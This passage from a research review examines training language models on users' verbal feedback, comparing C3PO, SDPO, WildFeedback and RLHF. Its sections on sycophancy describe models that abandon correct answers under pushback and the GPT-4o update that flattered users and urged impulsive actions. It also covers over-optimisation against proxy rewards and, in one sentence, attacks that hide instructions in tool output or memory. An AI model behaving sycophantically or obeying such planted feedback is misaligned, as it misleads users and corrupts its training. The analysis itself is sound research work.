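The token-level advantages suggest a plausible reason for this. A reference solution usually differs from the model's answer in approach and wording. Given the reference solution, the teacher assigned negative advantages to nearly every token, even when the model's answer was entirely correct. The negative advantages clustered around the error when the teacher was given the aligned critique instead. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument for minimal contrast.

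How the critique referred to the model's work also mattered. Calling a step correct without repeating it led to mild penalties on that step. Repeating a wrong step in full before correcting it made the teacher favour the wrong step, apparently because language models tend to continue text they have already seen. But quotation can also help. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), quoting the error helped the teacher locate it, and explaining the error led to a correction.

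Users rarely write critiques like these. For example, "I said YES or NO only" doesn't quote the faulty words, so the model has to find them, which is easy in a four-word answer but harder in a long report.

### General rules and single corrections

The methods in this section need different things from the person giving feedback. The table compares their main tests with C3PO's.

| Method | Source of the prompts | Source of the feedback | What limits the change to the right prompts |
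|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO | Mostly GPT-4, written for each piece of feedback | People and GPT-4, one sentence each | Losses on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Existing datasets | GPT-5-nano, a comment on each answer | The comment has to be in the prompt |
| SDPO on conversations | Real users | The same users' next messages | No separate term |
| Reinforcement learning from text feedback | Existing datasets | Qwen3-235B, a critique of each first attempt | No separate term |
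| Step-aligned critiques | Existing dataset | QwQ-32B, a critique of each answer | No separate term |

SDPO avoids one source of error by not using synthetic prompts, since no model has to predict which requests the user had in mind. But it gets only one training example from each complaint, while C3PO builds hundreds of training pairs from feedback the user states once. In the experiment with the simulated user, SDPO needed dozens of replies to change the model's style reliably, and few real users would repeat themselves that often.

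The examples also leave the rule unstated. From "I said YES or NO only", a model could learn to give one-word answers to yes-or-no questions, to obey explicit limits on format, or to write less in general. The update makes the comma less likely in one answer, which is consistent with all three rules. C3PO's near-scope prompts help determine which rule is right. SDPO would need other conversations for this, such as one in which a user asks a yes-or-no question and welcomes an explanation.

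Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, criticise SDPO on user conversations for this reason, noting that it is unclear which preferences the model has learnt and whether they carry over. Their system writes its guesses about the user as sentences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as evidence accumulates. These guesses are in the model's prompt both when it answers and when it acts as the teacher. This did better than self-distillation on the raw conversation history in eight of nine comparisons. For Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, the win rate over the untrained model rose from 84.5% to 88.9% when simulated users gave feedback on writing style. People can read the sentences to see what the system has inferred about a user, but the sentences have to stay in the prompt, as with a feedback-conditional policy.

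Learning to reproduce corrections doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them. In a pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on corrections that a program had verified. The models became better at predicting corrections to new problems, but they recovered less often than models trained with ordinary self-distillation when they had to continue from a wrong step on their own.

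### Whether the corrections spread

None of the main experiments on feedback-conditional policies, SDPO on conversations, reinforcement learning from text feedback or step-aligned critiques measures overgeneralisation as Stephan and colleagues did. Kleine Buening and colleagues use benchmarks to check that the model keeps its general abilities, which is roughly the purpose of C3PO's out-of-scope prompts, but they include nothing like near-scope prompts. In the personalisation experiments, the simulated user wanted the same style in every answer, so a model that applied the style everywhere would get the best possible score.

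The near-zero advantages for unrelated follow-ups don't address this either. They stop the model from learning from messages that aren't about its answer, but a relevant correction can still affect other prompts. If a user asks for a more formal email to a client, SDPO makes "Hey" less likely in that email, and nothing in the loss preserves "Hey" in an email to a friend.

Adhinarta and colleagues come closest to measuring unwanted spread. They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on four others. The teacher saw correct answers instead of user comments. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the subjects not used in training.

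| Trained on | Change elsewhere with SDPO | Change elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

After SDPO training on physics, accuracy at using software tools fell from 57.9% to an average of 12.5%, though the result varied a lot between runs. SDPO trains on the model's own answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting might suggest that this limits such losses, but Adhinarta and colleagues note that the protection depends on the teacher staying close to the model. A teacher that can see the solution may write very differently from the model, which then learns the teacher's style along with its knowledge.

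Training on critiques may disturb a model's other behaviour less than training on solutions. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) measures separately how much a model learns and how much it retains. When the model wrote its own feedback for the teacher, the best settings matched the largest gain from supervised fine-tuning without any loss of earlier abilities. That experiment covered only chemistry and a mathematics task with altered rules, and it did not test whether the new behaviour appeared where it didn't belong.

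Researchers could test directly whether SDPO applies feedback too broadly by training a model on requests for more formal work emails, then comparing the emails it writes to friends before and after training. If those also became more formal, researchers could add C3PO's supervised losses on near-scope prompts to SDPO's loss, but someone would then have to supply those prompts, work that SDPO was meant to avoid.

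## Errors in the feedback and in how models interpret it

Training on feedback helps only if the feedback is sound and the models interpret it as the user intended. Stephan and colleagues acknowledge that C3PO's pairs represent the desired change only to the extent that the model interprets the feedback correctly. Errors can come from the user's comment or from the models that interpret it, rewrite the answers and score the result. Later steps can also hide earlier errors.

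### What users' comments contain

Most comments in real conversations are less tidy than the rules in C3PO's experiments. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people mostly try out and compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault or asking for something missing.

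Such feedback is hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed 64% of all the messages that contained feedback.

Refusals explained few of the complaints, because they made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers and were about equally common whether or not a complaint followed. Praise was not always a sign of a good answer, because some users praised the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused. Requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average.

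Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps produce better training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of answer. The table shows results for the WildChat data on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

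| Answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

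Of the three training sets, the one that used the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, so a model that has learnt to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely. On the LMSYS data, a reward model's comparison of new answers written with and without the complaint also showed no advantage from using it. The reward model preferred the answer written using the complaint 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time when it did not.

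### Evidence that the comments are useful

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such comparisons underrate feedback because the judges miss the improvement. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini-3-Flash make four faulty versions of each, planting a different kind of error in each version, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. For each of the 2,000 faulty answers, Gemini also wrote a user comment on how to fix the error. They added 1,000 real comments from a collection of open chat data.

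Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised every answer twice, once with the comment and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column is limited to cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the fault, so a judge should always prefer that revision.

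| Errors and reviser | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real comments, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real comments, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are convincing, because the right correction was known and human annotators largely agreed with the model's verdicts on what had been fixed. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The results for real comments are less convincing, because kappa was only 0.24 and "fixed" meant only that the revision did what the comment asked, which is more likely if the reviser has read the comment.

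The two studies are compatible because a comment can help a model repair the answer it refers to even if the repaired answer is not a good training example for other prompts. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe, then say it should be vegan. Training on the revised answer would teach the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out comments like this and kept 47.9% of all comments. The discarded comments are closer to what C3PO is meant for, since it can train a separate adapter for one user.

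Many complaints are about things users disagree on. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which users of a Chinese chatbot had shown dissatisfaction. Long-windedness, misread intentions and incomplete answers accounted for 63.8% of the failures, and factual errors for 6.8%. The researchers balanced the sample across task types, so these are not the rates in everyday use.

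### How WildFeedback builds pairs from comments

C3PO generates prompts for a general rule, whereas *WildFeedback*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), builds each preference pair from a complaint in a single real conversation. GPT-4 searches WildChat for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each, and summarises what the user seems to want, for example "concise and direct answers". The conversation up to the criticised answer becomes the prompt. The criticised answer becomes the worse one in the pair, and GPT-4 writes the better one from instructions that include the summary. This produced 20,281 pairs.

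In a second version, which is closer to C3PO, the model being trained writes both answers and sees the summary only when writing the one meant to be better. The resulting data was much less reliable. More than 70% of GPT-4's preferred answers matched the user's wishes better than the alternative, but only about half of the smaller models' did. Shi and colleagues therefore discarded the pairs that failed this check, which left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model. C3PO has no such filter. Its feedback is clearer than a summary of someone's complaint, so its failure rate may be lower, but nobody has reported measuring it.

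Detecting feedback is also uncertain. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on dissatisfaction with a kappa of 0.50. It found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, whereas Liu and colleagues, who defined feedback more broadly, found it in the second user message of 30 out of 34 conversations.

### When models fail to follow correct feedback

Even correct feedback may not lead to a correct revision. In *Feedback Friction*, models got up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback after each failure from a model that had access to the correct answer. Claude 3.7 and several Llama models still fell short of the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. Of the problems Claude 3.7 never solved, 63% to 100% were due to its failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the benchmark and on whether it used extended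 thinking. The models' confidence in their first answers did not explain the failures.

More recent models do much better when the feedback is exact. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 99.0%, but Qwen3-1.7B on only 17.4%.

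Among the smaller models, size was a poor predictor of how well a model revised. On the word-count tasks, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 79.4% of the time, Qwen3-8B 9.6% and Ministral-8B 5.8%. Llama still led the models it was paired with by at least 42 points when both started from the same draft, so the difference came from how they revised. Since C3PO uses the model's own revisions and gives it only one attempt at each, two models of the same size could produce data of very different quality.

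Tasks with several requirements remain harder. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions of failed attempts at instruction following, specialist reasoning and coding. Claude labelled 44% of the revisions as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. Revisions that addressed all the feedback could still fail because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

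In one case, GPT-5.2 was instructed to advise on side jobs and decline other topics. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that it should have declined. Over the next attempts it kept answering the question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions. C3PO would add a revision like this to its data as the better answer, which would train the model to recommend pet portraits over live event painting instead of declining.

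A critique can also be unhelpful because its writer doesn't know what the user cares about. On the specialist reasoning tasks, critiques from a model that could not see the grading criteria led to fixes for 36.8% of the failed requirements, about the same as starting again without a critique (36.5%). Critiques written with access to the criteria led to fixes for 73.8%. In C3PO, when Mistral writes its notes on an old answer, it has the user's sentence of feedback but not any preferences the user left unstated.

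### When models follow incorrect feedback

Models can also be too willing to accept a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a model starts with accuracy $a$, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

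$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive when $a < c/(c+k)$. Qwen3-4B started at 66.0%, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. But when it could use no more than 96 tokens to reply, it corrected only 12.3%, and its accuracy fell slightly. The formula also shows why the same deference does more harm in a model that is usually right, since it has more correct answers to lose.

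Models' tendency to drop an answer when the user objects appears to come from later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. The tendency was largely absent before fine-tuning and present in every fine-tuned version. If the objection named an alternative answer, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

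Models differ in how readily they accept a wrong correction. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the GPT model did not adopt misleading answers that a user suggested, but it also tended to keep its own wrong answers. All the other models adopted misleading answers to some extent, Mistral most consistently. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested models that were told only whether their answer was right. They almost always kept a correct answer when told it was correct, but often failed to find the right answer when told theirs was wrong.

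C3PO's revision step does not allow the model to reject feedback, so a model that follows its instructions perfectly will also incorporate any mistakes in that feedback. Tayal and colleagues point out that methods that show the model the critique during training may similarly teach it to follow critiques whether or not they are correct.

### Judges that share the error

Model judges are often the last check for these errors, but they also make mistakes. In WildFeedback, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers using a checklist of the user's preferences and agreed with human annotators 57% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often favoured the answer that ignored the user's wishes. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which leading models systematically overestimated the quality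 of conversations, compared with real users' reactions.

The judge in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study tended to reward changes in style over corrections of substance. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen's revisions of the planted errors, it picked the correct one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without the comment, but 72.2% of the time if it needed the comment. Qwen3-8B chose correctly between its own revisions in 67.6% of cases, compared with about 81% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Gemini-3.1-Pro is also a stronger model, so this gap does not measure the effect of self-judging alone.

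GPT-4 sees the feedback when it grades C3PO's answers, which should help it notice the relevant change, but it also wrote the prompts. If it misread the scope of 10 comments in every 100 when writing them, an independent grader with the same error rate would misread only about one of those ten and could catch errors in the other nine. GPT-4 may repeat all ten mistakes. It is more likely to catch errors in the revisions, because Mistral writes those.

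WildFeedback has a similar weakness. GPT-4 summarises the user's complaint, and the summary serves both as the instruction for writing the better answer and as the checklist for judging it. If the summary is wrong, an answer that follows it will still pass the check.

### Mistaken, harmful and conflicting feedback

Some feedback is wrong even if every model interprets it correctly. If a user who writes invoices in a country with a 20% sales tax tells the model to apply 15%, C3PO would generate hundreds of invoice requests, mark the answers with the wrong rate as better, and train the model to stop using the right rate. As Stephan and colleagues describe it, the method has no step for checking whether feedback is true or safe.

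Shi and colleagues took some precautions against harmful preferences, such as a wish for explicit content. They added "The response should be safe" to the instructions for preferred answers and used OpenAI's moderation tool to remove some conversations. C3PO relies on the original model to refuse such requests. If the model refused to revise an answer, however, its refusal would enter the data as the better answer to what might be an ordinary request.

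Feedback can also come from someone other than the user. Tayal and colleagues describe attacks that hide instructions in the output of software tools or plant false entries in a system's memory, and they call for ways to verify where feedback came from. Such attacks matter more in training than in a single conversation because their effect lasts.

Conflicting feedback is harder to resolve once it has been trained into the model's weights. If a user asks for short emails in March and detailed ones in June, a system that stores the requests as text can identify the newer one. If the system instead trains an adapter on each request and adds the two together, the order of the requests is lost, and the result depends on how strongly each adapter affects the output. The user may also have meant both requests, for different recipients, which only the user can confirm.

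### How one sentence multiplies an error

C3PO turns one sentence into as many as 768 pairs for training, which may look like a large sample of the user's preferences but is still a single observation. Suppose the error in each pair has two parts: one that all the pairs share, because they come from the same sentence and the same interpretation, and one that varies independently from pair to pair. If their variances are $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the average error over $n$ pairs has a variance of

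$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 768 pairs, the second term almost disappears, so an occasional clumsy revision does little harm. Generating more pairs does not reduce the shared error, however, and makes the model learn that error more consistently. By contrast, when many people each label a few comparisons, one person's mistake affects only a small part of the data.

### Checks that could catch an error

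The table lists some possible checks and whether anyone has tried them.

| Check | What it could catch | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the user sample prompts and revisions | Wrong scope, misread wishes, poor revisions | No published test with C3PO |
| Discarding pairs whose better answer ignores the feedback | Failed revisions | Used in WildFeedback and Direct Principle Feedback, not in C3PO |
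| Held-out prompts from the same generator | Failure to learn from the data | Yes, with C3PO |
| Held-out requests from the user's own history | Wrong scope, missing types of request | No published test with C3PO |
| A judge from a different model family | Errors that the prompt writer and grader share | Compared on single revisions, not with C3PO |
| Removing the adapter | Nothing, but it undoes an error after someone notices | C3PO's experiments only added adapters |

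Showing samples to the user before training seems the most promising remedy, because only the user knows what the feedback meant. The check need not take long. If 10% of the pairs are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one wrong pair. For errors of scope, a few borderline cases would be more useful than random ones. The user could mark, for example, whether the feedback covers an email to a whole team that includes the boss. The check would work less well for long or technical answers, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found were too difficult for their human annotators to compare. It would also miss mistakes in the feedback itself, since a user who asked for the wrong tax rate would approve invoices that used it.

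C3PO trains each adapter separately from the same original model, so developers can remove one by subtracting its change, which restores the earlier weights exactly, apart from rounding. Subtraction would not be enough if they had trained later adapters on top of a faulty one or used the model's answers as training data. They would then need the original feedback sentence for each adapter and a record of what they had built on it, and they would have to retrain whatever came after the mistake.

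## Verbal feedback and RLHF compared

RLHF and C3PO both start from pairs of answers in which one counts as better, use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the pairs into a reward, and limit how far training moves the language model from its starting point. But C3PO gets its pairs from the model's own revisions instead of people's choices.

Stephan and colleagues justify this change mainly by arguing that preference data are expensive and tedious to collect, whereas a sentence of feedback is quick to write. They also object that RLHF does nothing to limit changes outside the context of the feedback. Their experiments don't test either claim against RLHF, because none of the five methods they compare with C3PO uses human comparisons. The DPO baseline comes closest, but it trains on C3PO's synthetic pairs. The paper therefore doesn't show how many human comparisons a model would need to learn the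 emoji rule, or how well that model would apply the rule only where it was meant to apply.

The table compares C3PO with RLHF in its standard form, using the figures for InstructGPT.

| | RLHF | C3PO |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | One sentence |
| What each judgement contains | Which answer is better | What to change, and where |
| What decides where a correction applies | The reward model, by generalising from comparisons | GPT-4, by writing prompts on both sides of the boundary |
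| Whose views count | Those of many raters, pooled | One user's |
| Main cost | Human labels, shared by all users | Computation, repeated for each piece of feedback |
| Answers used in training | New ones from the current model | A fixed set from before training |
| Likely failure under heavy optimisation | Answers that score well but that people would dislike | Exaggerated differences between revisions and original answers |

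### What a judgement contains and what it costs

A comparison contains at most one bit of information, and usually less because raters make mistakes. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is what we would expect if each independently picked the better answer 84% of the time. A comparison would then contain just over a third of a bit.

The emoji sentence contains much more information than a comparison, but C3PO also relies on what language models have already learned about work emails and how to write them. Learning from comparisons relies less on this, because a rater can reward a quality that the model could not produce on request, as long as it sometimes appears in the model's outputs by chance.

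The user only has to write a sentence, but each piece of feedback then requires GPT-4 to write about 1,900 prompts, the model to write about 3,800 answers and revisions, and developers to run a separate round of training. RLHF needs far more human work, but only once for everyone who uses the model. C3PO's efficiency advantage is therefore clearest when one person wants a few rules, and it shrinks as the number of users and rules grows.

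RLHF may also come to need fewer labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the reward slightly differently. For every prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers, and the rater sees the two for which the networks' predictions of the preferred answer vary most. If the task is to label a comment's sentiment, for instance, the reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a pair such as "positive" and "Neutral." is more informative.

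This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. But the raters were simulated by a larger reward model that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real people's choices are less regular, so they might produce a smaller gain.

### Whose preferences count, and where they apply

RLHF usually fits a single reward model to all raters' choices. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that raters can disagree because they hold different values or read a request differently, and that how developers combine their choices determines which views the model learns. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the usual loss combines choices much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank.

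An invented example shows the effect. Suppose 60% of raters like work emails best with no emojis, next best with one, and least with many. The other 40% like one emoji best, then many, then none. If each pair of styles comes up equally often, these are the results:

| Style | Wins against no emojis | Wins against one emoji | Wins against many emojis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emojis | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
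| One emoji | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Many emojis | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Using one emoji gets the highest reward, although most raters would prefer none. That compromise may be a reasonable shared default, since nobody ranks it last, but it is wrong for the user whose boss dislikes emojis. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites analyses in which a single pooled reward can, in the worst case, serve a varied population very badly.

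*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of raters' choices reflect stable preferences, some depend on how the question is asked, and others reflect no preference at all. Unprompted feedback has an advantage here, because a user who bothers to complain about emojis probably cares about them.

C3PO trains an adapter on one user's sentence of feedback, so it avoids pooling feedback from different users. It would be less useful to a company that wanted a single rule for all its users, because it cannot weigh one person's feedback against another's.

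RLHF can learn that a preference applies only in some contexts, but it needs comparisons from those contexts. If one prompt in 1,000 were an email to a boss, InstructGPT's ranking data would include about 33 such prompts, judged by people with different bosses. C3PO uses GPT-4 to generate hundreds of relevant prompts. GPT-4 may misjudge where the preference applies, but anyone can spot the mistake by reading the near-scope prompts, whereas a reward model's mistake can be found only through its scores.

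### Imitation learning from language feedback

Researchers were training models on written comments before C3PO. In imitation learning from language feedback, a person describes what is wrong with a model's answer, and a model uses the comment to rewrite it. Developers keep the good rewrites and fine-tune the original model on them, without the comment in the prompt. Scheurer and colleagues tried an early version on summaries in 2022. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) formalised the method and extended it to code.

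In their account, the aim is to bring the model close to a target distribution in which better answers are more probable:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}R(x,y)\Big).$$

Here $R$ is the quality of an answer. Unlike the optimum in RLHF, this target does not include a reference model. Sampling from it directly is impractical because good answers are rare, so the comments help find them. In practice, training reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the best rewrite for each prompt and does not use the rejected answers.

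For the code test, Chen and colleagues used short Python problems that a 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 attempts. People explained the errors, a second copy of the model learnt to correct code from such explanations, and a program kept only the corrections that passed every test. Fine-tuning on 78 of these corrections raised the share of new problems solved on the first attempt from 26% to 36%. Training on the dataset's own solutions to the same problems gave 22%, and on corrections written by people, 33%.

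Chen and colleagues suggest that the dataset's solutions helped less because more of them differed from what the model would normally write, whereas both kinds of correction stayed closer to it. This explanation is also an argument for C3PO's use of revisions. The test had only 100 problems, so the three-point lead of the model's corrections over the human ones is weak evidence that the model's were better.

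Annotators took 27 minutes on average to explain an error and correct the program, and earned $23 each time. At that rate, the 122 comments the method used would have taken about 55 hours and cost $2,800. Saying "no emojis" is much easier than diagnosing a bug, so the low cost that Stephan and colleagues claim for verbal feedback applies to simple rules about behaviour, not to all written feedback.

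The summarisation test is more relevant to RLHF because the same annotators supplied both kinds of feedback. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, an annotator chose between two summaries, commented on the main fault of a third and wrote an ideal summary. Imitation learning used the comments, and the reward model was trained on the choices. Other people then compared each method's summaries with the human-written ones.

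| Method, with 5,000 training posts | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on rewrites that used the comments | 31.3% |
| The same, with the reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

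Even without the comments, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model gave better results than every fine-tuned model, whether trained on 100, 1,000 or 5,000 posts. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models wrote only one summary per post. Picking the best of many answers is also a substitute for RLHF, which trains the model itself to write better answers.

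The combination did best, which suggests that the model learned different things from comments and comparisons. But its score comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far better than GPT-3 at summarising and revising.

### Critiques inside an RLHF loop

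A more recent study, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), uses critiques to improve the reward model. It covers tasks where experts can judge answers well but can judge only a few, so a cheaper proxy model has to grade most of the answers during training.

Relying on a proxy leads to over-optimisation. In one of Ye and Benton's baselines, the proxy graded answers using the expert's instructions but had no access to the expert's critiques. The expert's scores for the trained model's answers rose at first along with the proxy's, but they were falling within a few hundred steps, even though training still rewarded answers that the proxy scored highly. The damage was hard to reverse. A KL penalty might have slowed the decline, but Ye and Benton trained the story-writing model without one.

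Their remedy is to update the proxy as the model changes:

1. The expert critiques and scores a first batch of answers, and the proxy learns to reproduce those critiques and scores.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the model to score well with the proxy.
3. After a few hundred steps, the expert critiques a batch of the model's new answers.
4. The proxy learns from these critiques, and training continues.

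Ye and Benton tested this in two settings, using stronger models in place of human experts. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Each proxy was a copy of the model being trained.

Each result is a share of the performance gap, which is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. That training used on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans.

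| How the proxy used the expert's feedback | Stories: gap recovered | Research plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a written rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

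The text of the critiques made a clear difference. When the proxy learnt only from the expert's scores, with as many samples as in the larger-batch version, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. The version trained on full critiques went 800 steps between updates and still recovered the whole gap. In another test, a proxy that learnt from critiques without scores did as well as one that had both.

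Some of this advantage may come from the proxy's output format rather than the information in the critiques. A proxy trained on critiques writes out its reasoning before giving a score, while the score-only version outputs a number directly. Ye and Benton also didn't test a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, the usual signal in RLHF.

Critiques of fresh answers also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B's training from the beginning, a proxy trained only on critiques of the original model's answers could not recover the full gap, but proxies from the second and third rounds could. The later critiques covered the kinds of answer that optimisation produces, which the first batch could not include.

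The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The method needs fewer samples, but still thousands. The smallest version with stories began with 3,000 critiques, which would take about 1,350 hours at the pace of Chen and colleagues' annotators. The method can get more out of scarce expertise in RLHF, but it does not replace a single sentence of feedback from a user.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

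An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how a flawed reward can affect a product. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

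OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

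This fits the definition of over-optimisation, since approval in the moment is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is good for someone. It is a less clear-cut case than Ye and Benton's experiment because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and has not published a curve showing quality rising and then falling. The choice and weighting of the signals may have contributed more to the fault than the amount of training.

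The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials track thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they were likely to miss the same problems as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

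Before restoring the old model, which took about a day, OpenAI changed the written instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and it reports that this quickly reduced much of the harm. This verbal remedy was possible because people had by then identified the fault. Testers had earlier noticed something wrong but had not named it as sycophancy, and verbal feedback depends on somebody being able to name the fault.

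### Whether fixed revision pairs avoid over-optimisation

Experiments with DPO suggest that C3PO is not safe from over-optimisation, even though it trains the model on a fixed set of pairs and has no separate reward model that could give high scores to strange new answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar losses. As the models moved away from the reference model, their summaries improved and then got worse. With weak KL constraints, quality peaked after about a quarter of an epoch. The smallest model deteriorated almost from the start.

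For DPO, neither the loss nor how accurately the implicit reward ranked answers predicted summary quality well. Someone running C3PO therefore could not rely on a falling loss to show that the emails are still good.

In a small example from the paper, a prompt has three possible answers, initially equally likely, and the data contain two contradictory pairs. One ranks the first answer above the second, and the other ranks them the opposite way. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two answers remain equally likely. It is equally low whether each has a probability of 50% or nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same ambiguity exists in larger problems, because any preference dataset covers only a tiny share of possible answers.

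C3PO's pairs all favour the revision, which should make them more consistent than human choices. But where revisions fail to apply the feedback, the remaining differences may conflict from one pair to the next, much like those in the example.

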